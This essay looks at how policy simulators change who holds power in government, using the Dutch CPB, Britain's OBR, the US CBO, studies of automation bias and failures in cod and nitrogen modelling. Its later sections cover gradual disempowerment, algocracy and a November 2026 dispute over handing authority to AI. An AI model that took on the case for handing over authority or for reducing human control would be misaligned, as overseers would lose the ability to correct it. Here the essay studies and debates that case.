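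Helbing's change of mind was smaller than it looks. The FuturICT proposal already called for a decentralised platform under democratic control, and self-organisation was one of its main themes. He later became much less confident that large-scale data and simulation would help people "manage" the world. In their 2025 paper *Revisiting Big Data Optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing warn against over-reliance on prediction and argue that the pursuit of optimality cannot succeed without a careful look at its ethical risks and side effects on society.

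Helbing's favourite alternative comes from his work on traffic. Jams can form on a busy road for no visible reason, when one driver brakes and those behind brake harder. According to Helbing, a central controller could not prevent these jams even by reading every driver's mind, but driver-assistance systems that respond to nearby cars could. This is a good argument for distributed control. But the engineers who design these systems still need a model of how jams form, and almost every driver wants to keep the traffic moving. People have no such shared goal in housing or pension policy, so distributing control among many local systems would not settle what each should aim for.

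## Who gains and who loses power when policy runs through a simulator?

Power goes mainly to the people who decide what a simulator calculates and who see its results first. These are usually officials in a finance ministry or an independent forecasting body. Legislators have less influence unless they can use a simulator themselves, and the people whose behaviour it represents usually have none. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions towards the centre, but a simulator also shifts power among the people already there.

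### Five sources of influence

The welfare ministry in the first example considered withdrawing 50p of benefit for each pound earned instead of 60p, which would cost £19 million a month. For the same money, it could keep the 60p rule and raise the maximum payment from £600 to £683.

| | Withdraw 50p | Pay up to £683 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | £19 million | £19 million |
| Gain for a household earning £500 | £50 | £83 |
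| What a claimant keeps of an extra £1 | 50p | 40p |

A minister who asks only what the 50p rule would cost never sees the right-hand column. Whoever commissions the work, often the finance ministry, therefore gains influence by choosing the question. The choice of which outcomes to report matters just as much. The 50p rule would look better in a report on work incentives, while the higher payment would look better in one on the poorest households. Modellers often make this choice by default, because a simulator can report only what someone has built into it.

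Modellers also gain power by choosing the behavioural assumptions. In the earlier tax example, increasing the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.8 made a tax rise lose money instead of raising it. A finance ministry employs economists who can dispute such an assumption, but most legislators see only the revenue total.

Ministries that hold tax and benefit records have an advantage over outsiders, because only the ministries have the data to check the other side's forecasts. A vendor can gain the same advantage over a ministry by keeping its data and methods secret. Officials can also run 50 versions of a reform in private and publish the one that suits them. If legislators could run the simulator themselves, they might find the £683 option and force a debate about it.

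In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry that simulation turns political questions into technical ones. Authority then moves from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and the parties that commission them, because everyone else has to defer to assumptions they can't question. A rough estimate may also gain authority if it enters the official record and later modellers calibrate against it. Ministers don't necessarily lose from this, because when a policy does harm, the developer, the commissioner and the policymaker can blame one another. Luo and colleagues think this is part of simulation's political appeal.

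The people in the simulation lose most when they don't know how it classifies them. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes a similar loss in American lending. Lenders once marked off poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, which anyone could see on a map. Credit scores replaced this with a separate number for each person, which made it harder for people to contest their treatment together. A simulator that sorts households into hundreds of types could have the same effect. A family would not know that a ministry had cut its benefit partly because simulated households of its type had coped well.

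### The Dutch planning bureau

In the Netherlands, opposition parties can have their plans simulated too. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a government agency, has analysed election programmes since 1986. Ten parties took part before the October 2025 election, and CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* ("Choices Mapped", 2025) presents the results.

CPB analyses a list of measures that each party submits rather than its published manifesto, so parties have to turn their promises into measures CPB can model. CPB also decides which outcomes to report. In 2025 it emphasised long-term effects more than before and looked separately at housing, education and innovation. It estimated that closing the basic health insurance package to new treatments could eventually save up to €7.7 billion. CPB adds that such choices affect access to care and its quality, but a loss of quality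 is hard to weigh against savings in euros.

Three parties proposed replacing most or all allowances and tax credits with a single household payment or a refundable credit. CPB concluded that this would make the system simpler but weaken the incentive to work, so people would eventually work fewer hours. CPB's estimate of that effect depends on its assumption about how strongly people respond to incentives, and few voters could judge that assumption.

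The 2025 campaign is direct evidence of CPB's influence. CPB found that under the plans of the VVD, a centre-right party, poverty would rise from 2.8% of the population to 3.5% by 2030. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that VVD politician Eric van der Burg conceded the point and defended the plans as "different choices". Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the VVD on television for pushing more than 150,000 people into poverty and said his own plans would lift 170,000 out. A hostile column by Jaspers (2025), *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, cites this as an example of parties wallowing in CPB's "illusory reality".

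The two poverty figures for the VVD don't quite match, since 0.7% of 18 million people is about 126,000. Timmermans may have compared the VVD's plans with CPB's baseline, its forecast if policy doesn't change, instead of with today's poverty rate. CPB's report uses both comparisons in different chapters, so a politician can pick the more damaging one.

But parties can refuse to take part and still win. According to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023), a growing number had stopped submitting their plans, arguing that CPB's models were "neo liberal" and considered only money. The far-right PVV did not submit its plans that year and won the most seats.

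CPB's influence continues after elections. It analysed the plans of the coalition that took office in February 2026 and found that low-income households would lose most, as DutchNews.nl's *New government's plans will reduce spending power* (2026) reported. Members of parliament then sent written questions, including one about how the plans would affect the surplus in the disability insurance funds. CPB (2026) replied that the plans would increase the surplus and that new figures would follow in March. Legislators could ask for a calculation, but they depended on CPB to do it.

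The defence of the system is that it makes parties say how they will pay for their promises and applies the same method to all of them. CPB says that its work is not voting advice and that participation is voluntary. *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) says that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties are more informative than the exact results. The 2025 edition warns readers not to treat its results as forecasts, because it includes measures that a government could not carry out in time. Timmermans ignored that warning in his claim about the number of people in poverty in 2030.

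### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for British Budgets. By law it may not assess alternatives to the government's policies, so opposition parties can't use it the way Dutch parties use CPB.

The OBR's forecast matters because the government ties its targets to it. In 2025 the main target was for revenue to cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30, and the OBR's central forecast determined whether the government was on course. Small changes in that forecast can move expected revenue by billions of pounds. Suppose the OBR cuts its growth forecast for a £3.5 trillion economy by 0.3 percentage points a year for five years. Forecast output ends up roughly £50 billion lower. If taxes take 38% of that, forecast revenue falls by nearly £20 billion, about twice the £10 billion margin by which the government expected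 to meet its target in March 2025.

In November 2025 the OBR lowered its growth forecast by 0.3 points, to an average of 1.5% a year, because it expected productivity to grow more slowly. The Budget that followed raised taxes by £26 billion. But the OBR also expected higher wages and prices, so before any new measures its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) raised the forecast for tax receipts in 2029–30 by £16 billion. The forecast for spending rose by £22 billion, so the margin against the target fell from £10 billion to £4 billion. The connection between the lower growth forecast and the tax rises is therefore more complicated than many people assumed.

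The government was therefore still on course to meet its target. It then added £11 billion of spending, largely to reverse welfare cuts and to lift a limit on benefits for families with more than two children. Without tax rises, that would have left it about £7 billion short. The tax rises covered the shortfall and increased the margin to £22 billion. The OBR's forecast for that year typically changes by £21 billion between one Budget and the next, so the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had a margin about as large as a typical revision. The unreliability of the forecasts may have mattered as much as the productivity downgrade.

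Reeves also knew the forecast before the public did. The OBR told the Treasury the result of its productivity review on 7 August and sent her the forecast with the £4 billion margin on 31 October. On 4 November she gave a speech warning that weak productivity had consequences for the public finances. Newspapers had been discussing much larger gaps, such as the £30 billion hole mentioned in City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*. After the OBR published its figures on 26 November, opponents accused Reeves of exaggerating the problem. She replied that £4 billion was too thin a margin.

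In the OBR's defence, its committee reported no pressure from ministers, advisers or officials to change its conclusions, and it published a log of its contacts with them. The downgrade also corrected an error, because the OBR had, by its own account, tended to overestimate growth by 0.7 percentage points over a five-year horizon. A government that wrote its own forecast would have had a strong incentive to keep the optimistic figure.

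Freedman (2026) argues more broadly in *The icebergs ahead* that the OBR is valuable because its forecast draws attention to problems that ministers are putting off. Governments can control or leak the rest of a Budget, but not the forecast. In 2025, however, the OBR itself accidentally made its report accessible too early on Budget day, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned.

The next year's Budget shows that a worse forecast doesn't have to lead to tax rises. In October 2026 conflict in the Middle East cut the margin by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The fall was bigger than the previous year's, but the new Chancellor, John Healey, accepted a smaller margin instead of making unpopular tax rises. The forecast constrains a government most when the margin is close to zero.

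### The US Congressional Budget Office

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to stop depending on the president's staff for budget figures. The CBO "scores" bills by estimating their effect on the budget, usually over ten years, while a congressional committee estimates the effects of tax changes.

Scores affect which bills survive partly because of Senate rules. The majority party can pass some budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100. But a senator can object to any provision that would increase deficits after the period the bill covers, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. An unfavourable score can therefore remove a provision that most senators support.

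Scores also matter politically. In March 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Eleven days later, Republican leaders cancelled a vote on it. The House passed a revised version in May, before the CBO had scored it. In July the Senate voted 51 to 49 against a much narrower bill, which the CBO had estimated would leave 16 million more people uninsured.

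The CBO's scores gave opponents their most quoted numbers, but it's hard to say how many votes they changed. Some Republicans opposed the House bill because it kept too much of the existing law, and Senator John McCain objected to the way his party had rushed the Senate version. The numbers also depended on the CBO's assumption that many people would drop their insurance once the government stopped penalising those without it. In 2018 the CBO reduced its estimate of that effect by about a third.

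Legislators also design bills to get good scores. The Affordable Care Act included a voluntary long-term care insurance scheme that required people to pay premiums for five years before they could claim anything. Because of this delay, the scheme appeared to save money over the CBO's ten-year window, accounting for about $70 billion of the $143 billion in deficit reduction projected for the whole package. The CBO warned that the scheme would add to deficits in later decades. The government abandoned it in 2011, before enrolling anyone, because officials could not find a way to make it pay for itself.

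The best evidence that the CBO restrains politicians is that it has disappointed the party that controlled it. In 1994, when Democrats held the White House and Congress, the CBO estimated that Bill Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, while the White House had forecast a $59 billion reduction. The plan never reached a vote in either chamber.

But a determined majority can change the comparison. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Republicans' main tax and spending bill would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Much of this was the cost of extending tax cuts that were due to expire. Senate Republicans adopted a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing, and the bill became law. The OBR's forecasts and the CBO's scores get much of their power from rules that politicians can rewrite.

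### The dual-use argument

A simulator can also give a government more power over the people it simulates. Luo and colleagues call such simulators dual-use, meaning the same technology can do great good or great harm. One of their examples is a model of how immigrants respond to policy, which a government could use to design better support with jobs, schooling or healthcare, or to find the most effective way to exclude and deport people.

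Suppose a simulator predicts that 70% of eligible immigrants will seek medical care after receiving letter A, 55% after letter B and 30% after letter C. A ministry that wants people to get treatment would send letter A, while one that wants them to leave the country would send letter C. Both can use the same simulator, and making it more accurate helps both. The stadium simulation described earlier could likewise help an attacker by showing where the crowd gets stuck.

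Inaccurate simulations can do harm too, by making discrimination look like a neutral finding. Suppose the law bars asylum seekers from working. Official records will then show that few of them have jobs, and a simulator built on those records may predict that they would not work even if the ban were lifted. A government could cite this prediction as a reason to keep the ban. Collecting more records while the ban is in force would not correct the error, because the ban is what produces the low employment they show.

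Luo and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical. Governments have also excluded people very effectively without simulators, and LLM agents so far do not reliably predict how particular groups behave. Still, a government that wants to drive immigrants out may have more to gain from simulation than one that wants to help them, because it can expect little cooperation from the immigrants themselves. A government that wants to help can ask them what they need or try out a letter with volunteers.

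### Could authority pass to the software?

In all these examples people keep the power to decide, even if the wrong people have it. Some writers expect the software to acquire that power. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, calls government by algorithm "algocracy" and models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's problem with government by experts. If some people know best what a government should do, it seems that they should decide, but other citizens may reasonably reject their authority. Danaher sees a similar threat from algorithms. If they make better decisions than people, governments will have a strong reason to rely on them, even if citizens can neither take part in the decisions nor follow the reasoning.

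Danaher considers two responses. "Resistance" means limiting the use of such systems, which gives up their benefits. "Accommodation" means keeping them while looking for ways to let people understand them and participate. He doubts that either can succeed without risking other things people value about making decisions together.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that Danaher's argument is too simple. It holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's obligations to them. On this view, the software's purpose matters a great deal. A claimant who loses a benefit is usually entitled to a reason, so using an opaque system to make that decision wrongs her. Using an opaque forecast of next year's growth doesn't wrong anyone in the same way, though a minister who raises taxes because of it may still owe the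 public an explanation.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways communities could lose the ability to govern themselves, one of which is that power drifts away from all humans. A government might deliberately hand a decision such as tax policy to a system (the paper cites the AI Economist). Or many organisations might each delegate a little more because no single step seems risky enough to refuse. Citizens would then find it hard to understand why the system acts as it does, because they would have to make sense of a long series of decisions.

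Power may instead concentrate among what the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite", which includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. Companies produce most large-scale machine-learning results, so they are best placed to build the systems governments would use. The two outcomes may be hard to tell apart, because an AI system that set taxes might appear to be in control when the company that wrote its objective, and could change it, held the power.

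Chan and colleagues also associate agency with four properties that help in judging how close a system is to governing: working out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a human in between, pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over long periods. The AI Economist's planner has the first, the third and, to some extent, the fourth, but it doesn't affect the world directly because no tax office carries out its schedules. A government would have to decide to give it that power, and Chan and colleagues stress that such a handover is not inevitable.

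### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report (Mills, 25 November 2026), cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to refuse to give it control.

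The report also includes past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He came closest to discussing economic policy in a 2024 essay, which described one possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. He has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

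Anthropic's rivals took the opposite position without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed it.

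Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He argued that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they use phrases about human control while building much the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

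As Castro points out, the leaders' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. They all say people should stay in control while selling systems that do more and more without people. The account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed sources, and the companies are competitors, so neither the accusations nor the denials are strong evidence of what any company will do.

Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply to a policy simulator. Estimating the cost of a tax is a task, while setting the tax is an act of government. But a finance minister could ask an AI system to design a tax schedule that raises £10 billion with the least harm to poor households. The system would complete the whole task, and parliament would vote on the result. If nobody in the ministry or parliament can say why one schedule is better than another, they keep their authority over the tax but have little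 real choice.

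## How does an institution lose its grasp, and has it happened?

A parliament that votes on a tax schedule nobody can explain still has authority, but it has lost its grasp on the policy. Institutions can lose their grasp in at least five ways: officials defer to a model's output, staff lose the skill to check it, simulated results become the data for later models, many institutions use the same model and so share its errors, or decisions come faster than anyone can review them.

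Parts of this have already happened without AI. Canada's fisheries department overestimated its cod stock for years, the Dutch government made permits depend on tiny amounts of nitrogen that its model could not reliably assign to a particular place, and central banks relied on models that mostly left out the banking sector. No well-documented case shows a public body losing its grasp because of LLM agents, but hardly any public bodies use them.

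### Deferring to the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can begin as a sensible habit. Suppose a simulator is wrong in one run out of 50, and checking a run takes a day. An official who checks every run finds one error every 50 days, so her manager will probably assign her other work, and the next error will then enter a policy unnoticed.

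A ministry can test for this by planting errors in the simulator's output and seeing whether officials catch them. Many experiments on deference work similarly, giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong or that other evidence contradicts. Counting how often officials overrule the simulator is not enough on its own, because they should rarely overrule a good one.

The best-known experiments on civil servants found no automation bias. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three experiments, which involved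 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively. These results don't rule out that participants trusted both too much.

The second experiment did find what the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, which used a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

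Other officials also use algorithms selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system and found that they followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might catch a faulty recommendation, but they might also ignore a correct one that contradicts their prejudices.

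*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of real discussions between caseworkers and found that they paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle. In an experiment with a child welfare tool, workers who had it were less likely than those who didn't to investigate the families it rated as high-risk.

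Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in their tasks, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

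### Better predictions, worse decisions

An official can also use a model's output sensibly as a prediction and still make a worse decision because of it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. Half considered defendants awaiting trial, and half considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each half, some participants saw an algorithm's risk score and others did not. Some estimated the risk that an applicant would default or that a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date, while others decided whether to approve the loan or release the defendant.

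Green and Chen separated these tasks because a score can change either how risky an applicant seems or how much risk the official will accept. They used the first group's estimates to infer how risky each applicant probably seemed to the second group.

For the loans, the scores made participants' estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. But the rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, because participants who saw a score became more cautious. When they perceived a 30% risk of default, they rejected the applicant about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for participants who saw no score. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the scores had changed only the perceived risk.

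The scores reduced detention overall but also made participants react more strongly to differences in risk. The researchers estimate that this stronger reaction widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Participants did not seem to notice the change in their own behaviour. Those who saw the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they gave it more weight. The participants were not officials and no real defendant or applicant was affected, so the size of the effect in government is unknown. But a finance ministry could have the same problem if its simulator forecasts the deficit to the nearest £100 million and gives no figures for loneliness or trust. Ministers might give more weight to the deficit without deciding that it mattered more.

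### Advice from language models

A language model can advise on almost any subject, and its fluent explanations make the advice more believable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes this point and summarises earlier research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

The experiment closest to everyday government work involved American food aid. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what income counts. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% correctly. The others saw "chatbot" suggestions that the researchers had written in advance to control how many were correct.

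| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the least accurate suggestions helped on average. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. They also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were always correct got only 65% right, compared with 22% without suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment doesn't show how often caseworkers would catch the errors at work by checking the rules.

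Giving people a source to check can make them less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, so removing citations would do some harm too.

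How often people follow wrong AI advice varies greatly. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers in fairly clear-cut scenarios, and 84.7% of its correct ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an identification task about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

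The largest study in a real institution found no sign of harm. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, around half of the country's total. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. They estimate that courts resolved 6.3% more cases in a district where a typical share of judges received both the assistant and training in using it. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments did not decline. The training also steered judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to spot. But appeals are an incomplete measure of quality, because a litigant may not notice a mistake or be able to afford to challenge it.

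None of these studies tested officials using a policy simulator, where deference may be harder to correct. A caseworker who gives wrong advice may find out when the agency turns down an application. A minister never sees what would have happened under a different policy, so officials get much less feedback to help them learn when to distrust a forecast.

### Losing the means to check

Deference is fairly easy to reverse while an institution still has people who can check the model. If staff stop doing a calculation, they gradually forget how. A ministry that expects software to do it also has little reason to train their successors, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". Because this disinvestment begins when people expect automation, a skill can disappear before the software is good enough to replace it.

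There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, comparing those done before their clinics introduced AI with those done after, when other patients were examined with it. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, so something else that changed over the same months may have contributed to the fall. A ministry could look for a similar decline by asking staff to predict the direction and rough size of a result before they run the simulator.

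Simulated results can also replace the data that would expose a simulator's errors. Suppose 60% of eligible families claim a benefit, but the ministry's simulator still uses a rate of 80%, which used to be correct. To save money, the ministry surveys only a quarter of the usual households and fills in the rest with simulated results. In the combined data, 75% claim, so the ministry recalibrates the simulator to 75%. Repeating this gives 71% and then 68%. After three rounds the figure is still 8 points too high, even though the simulator was adjusted to match the combined data each time. The ministry could detect the error by comparing the surveyed households with the simulated ones, but only if it has recorded which are which.

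Agencies that share a model lose another check on their mistakes. Suppose five agencies each have a model with a 10% chance of missing some danger. If the models' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If the agencies use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, and officials may wrongly take the agencies' agreement as confirmation. One sign of shared errors is that different agencies' forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Simulators with different names may still share errors if they use the same language model.

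Finally, review can fall behind. A team that can examine 500 decisions a month sees half of them if the agency makes 1,000, but only 1% if software increases the number to 50,000. Review can also fall behind changes to the model. If a supplier updates a simulator every three months and an evaluation takes six months, officials will always be reading about a version they no longer use. An agency can track the share of decisions that someone reviews before they take effect only if it knows where its staff use AI, and it may not. In a study of eight public administrations, the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, found that civil servants often try out commercial AI tools outside official channels.

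### Northern cod

In the 1980s Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans used a model to set quotas for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador. The model worked backwards from the catch. If boats caught a million eight-year-old cod this year, there must have been at least a million seven-year-olds last year. This method works well for generations that boats have mostly caught already, but it provides little information about young fish still in the sea. To estimate the current stock, the department calibrated the model to its own surveys and to trawlers' hourly catch of cod.

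The trawlers' catch rates were misleading, because crews had become better at finding cod and the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals. Suppose a stock falls from 1 million tonnes to 500,000, but trawlers still catch as much per hour as before. A model that relies on catch rates will still show 1 million tonnes, so a quota meant to take 20% of the stock will be 200,000 tonnes, which is 40% of the actual stock. The real error was about this large. In 1989 the department's scientists concluded that boats had been taking cod at no less than about twice the intended rate.

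There had been warnings. Fishers who worked close to shore in small boats had seen their catches decline, and in 1986 biologists working for them argued that the department was overestimating the stock. The department largely stuck to its assessment. Its model was wrong, and it also gave too little weight to evidence from outside the model. Another warning sign was that later assessments kept lowering the estimates for earlier years, whereas random errors would have led to about as many upward revisions as downward ones.

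After 1989 the government's decisions became a bigger problem than the model. The new assessment implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes, but the government was worried about jobs and set it at 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse. But the government knew in 1989 that it had been allowing far too much fishing, so a better model would have helped only if ministers had been willing to follow it.

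The stock's official status still depends heavily on modelling choices. In 2023 the department revised its model to include older data, which lowered the threshold below which it places the stock in the "critical zone". Under the new threshold, the cod had been out of that zone for several years. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024.

### The Dutch nitrogen model

AERIUS is a Dutch government model that calculates how much nitrogen from a farm, road or building site will land on protected nature areas, where too much of it harms plants. It became decisive for permits after May 2019, when the country's highest administrative court struck down the existing system. Under that system, the government had approved projects partly because it expected future nitrogen reductions. The court objected to relying on those reductions, not to the accuracy of AERIUS. After the ruling, many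 more projects needed their own calculation.

AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a project would add to each hectare, and developers may need a permit if it adds more than 0.005 moles a year to any hectare of vulnerable nature. This is 0.07 grams, about the weight of three grains of rice. A typical hectare of Dutch nature already receives well over 1,000 moles a year, and no instrument could measure such a small addition.

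In 2020 a government-appointed committee under the scientist Leen Hordijk concluded that the Dutch system for measuring and modelling nitrogen was good enough at the national level. But it judged the AERIUS model unsuitable for granting permits, because the calculations were far more detailed than the science could support. It also criticised AERIUS for treating sources unequally, since the model counted nitrogen from road traffic only up to 5 kilometres away but had no such limit for farms. In 2022 the government set a 25-kilometre limit for all sources, which made their treatment more equal, but the model still produced a figure for each hectare.

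Most of the fault lies in how the government used AERIUS. Errors in different places partly cancel out, so a forecast can be reliable for a whole country but unreliable for one hectare. European law requires a government to be certain that a project won't harm a protected site, and a model that always produces a number seems to offer that certainty. Officials could understand the model and have it checked, but they could not easily stop relying on it, because the permit system was built around its results.

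In April 2025 the government said it wanted to raise the threshold 200-fold, to 1 mole. Supporters of a higher threshold argue that the model can't reliably attribute smaller amounts to a particular project. The main objection is that small amounts add up. If 100 projects each added 0.9 moles to the same hectare, none would reach the threshold, but together they would add 90 moles. Nitrogen was still holding up permits when a new government took office in February 2026.

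### Central-bank models before 2008

Before the financial crisis, the standard models at central banks largely left out the financial sector. A typical model contained no banks, so it could not simulate a bank failure. Households and firms in the model borrowed at close to the central bank's interest rate and never defaulted.

In September 2007 Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, presented simulations of a 20% fall in house prices. They suggested that the damage would be modest if the Fed cut interest rates quickly. The models left out banks, and in the simulations falling prices mainly made homeowners poorer, so they spent less. In reality, falling prices also caused huge losses on mortgages, and banks stopped lending to one another because they didn't know which of them would go bankrupt. The Fed had cut rates almost to zero by the end of 2008, but unemployment still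 reached 10% in 2009. House prices also fell by more than 20%, so the missing banks don't explain all of the difference between the simulations and what happened.

Leaving out the banks was a reasonable simplification for forecasting inflation in calm years. The mistake was to rely on such a model for reassurance about a danger it could not represent. Better theory had existed since the 1990s, when Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, helped develop a model in which falling asset prices make it harder to borrow, which deepens a recession. In 2010 he argued that the crisis had been more a failure of economic engineering and management than of economic science.

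Central banks in many countries also used similar models, so comparing results was unlikely to reveal what they had all left out. But no central bank had to follow its model. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, later said that policymakers had felt "abandoned by conventional tools" in the crisis. They relied on judgement and historical experience instead, and lent on a scale that their models had not prescribed. Central banks could do this because they still had people who knew how banking panics work, and the authority to act without a forecast.

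### Two warnings about AI

In each of these cases, people could eventually recognise the problem and act on it. Some writers fear that AI will remove that ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

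Companies and governments would move in this direction without anyone planning it, because those that kept people closely involved would fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Efforts to resist in one area would also meet pressure from others. If a state tried to protect jobs, for instance, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could lobby against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose their influence as a result, and possibly go extinct.

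If this argument is right, an institution's grasp is not enough. A ministry might understand its simulator perfectly and still use it to serve whoever provides its revenue. Oil-rich states are a partial test, since they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So an existing institution can survive the loss of one incentive, although Norway still needs its people to work.

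*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A recession, a war or a political backlash could break that sequence.

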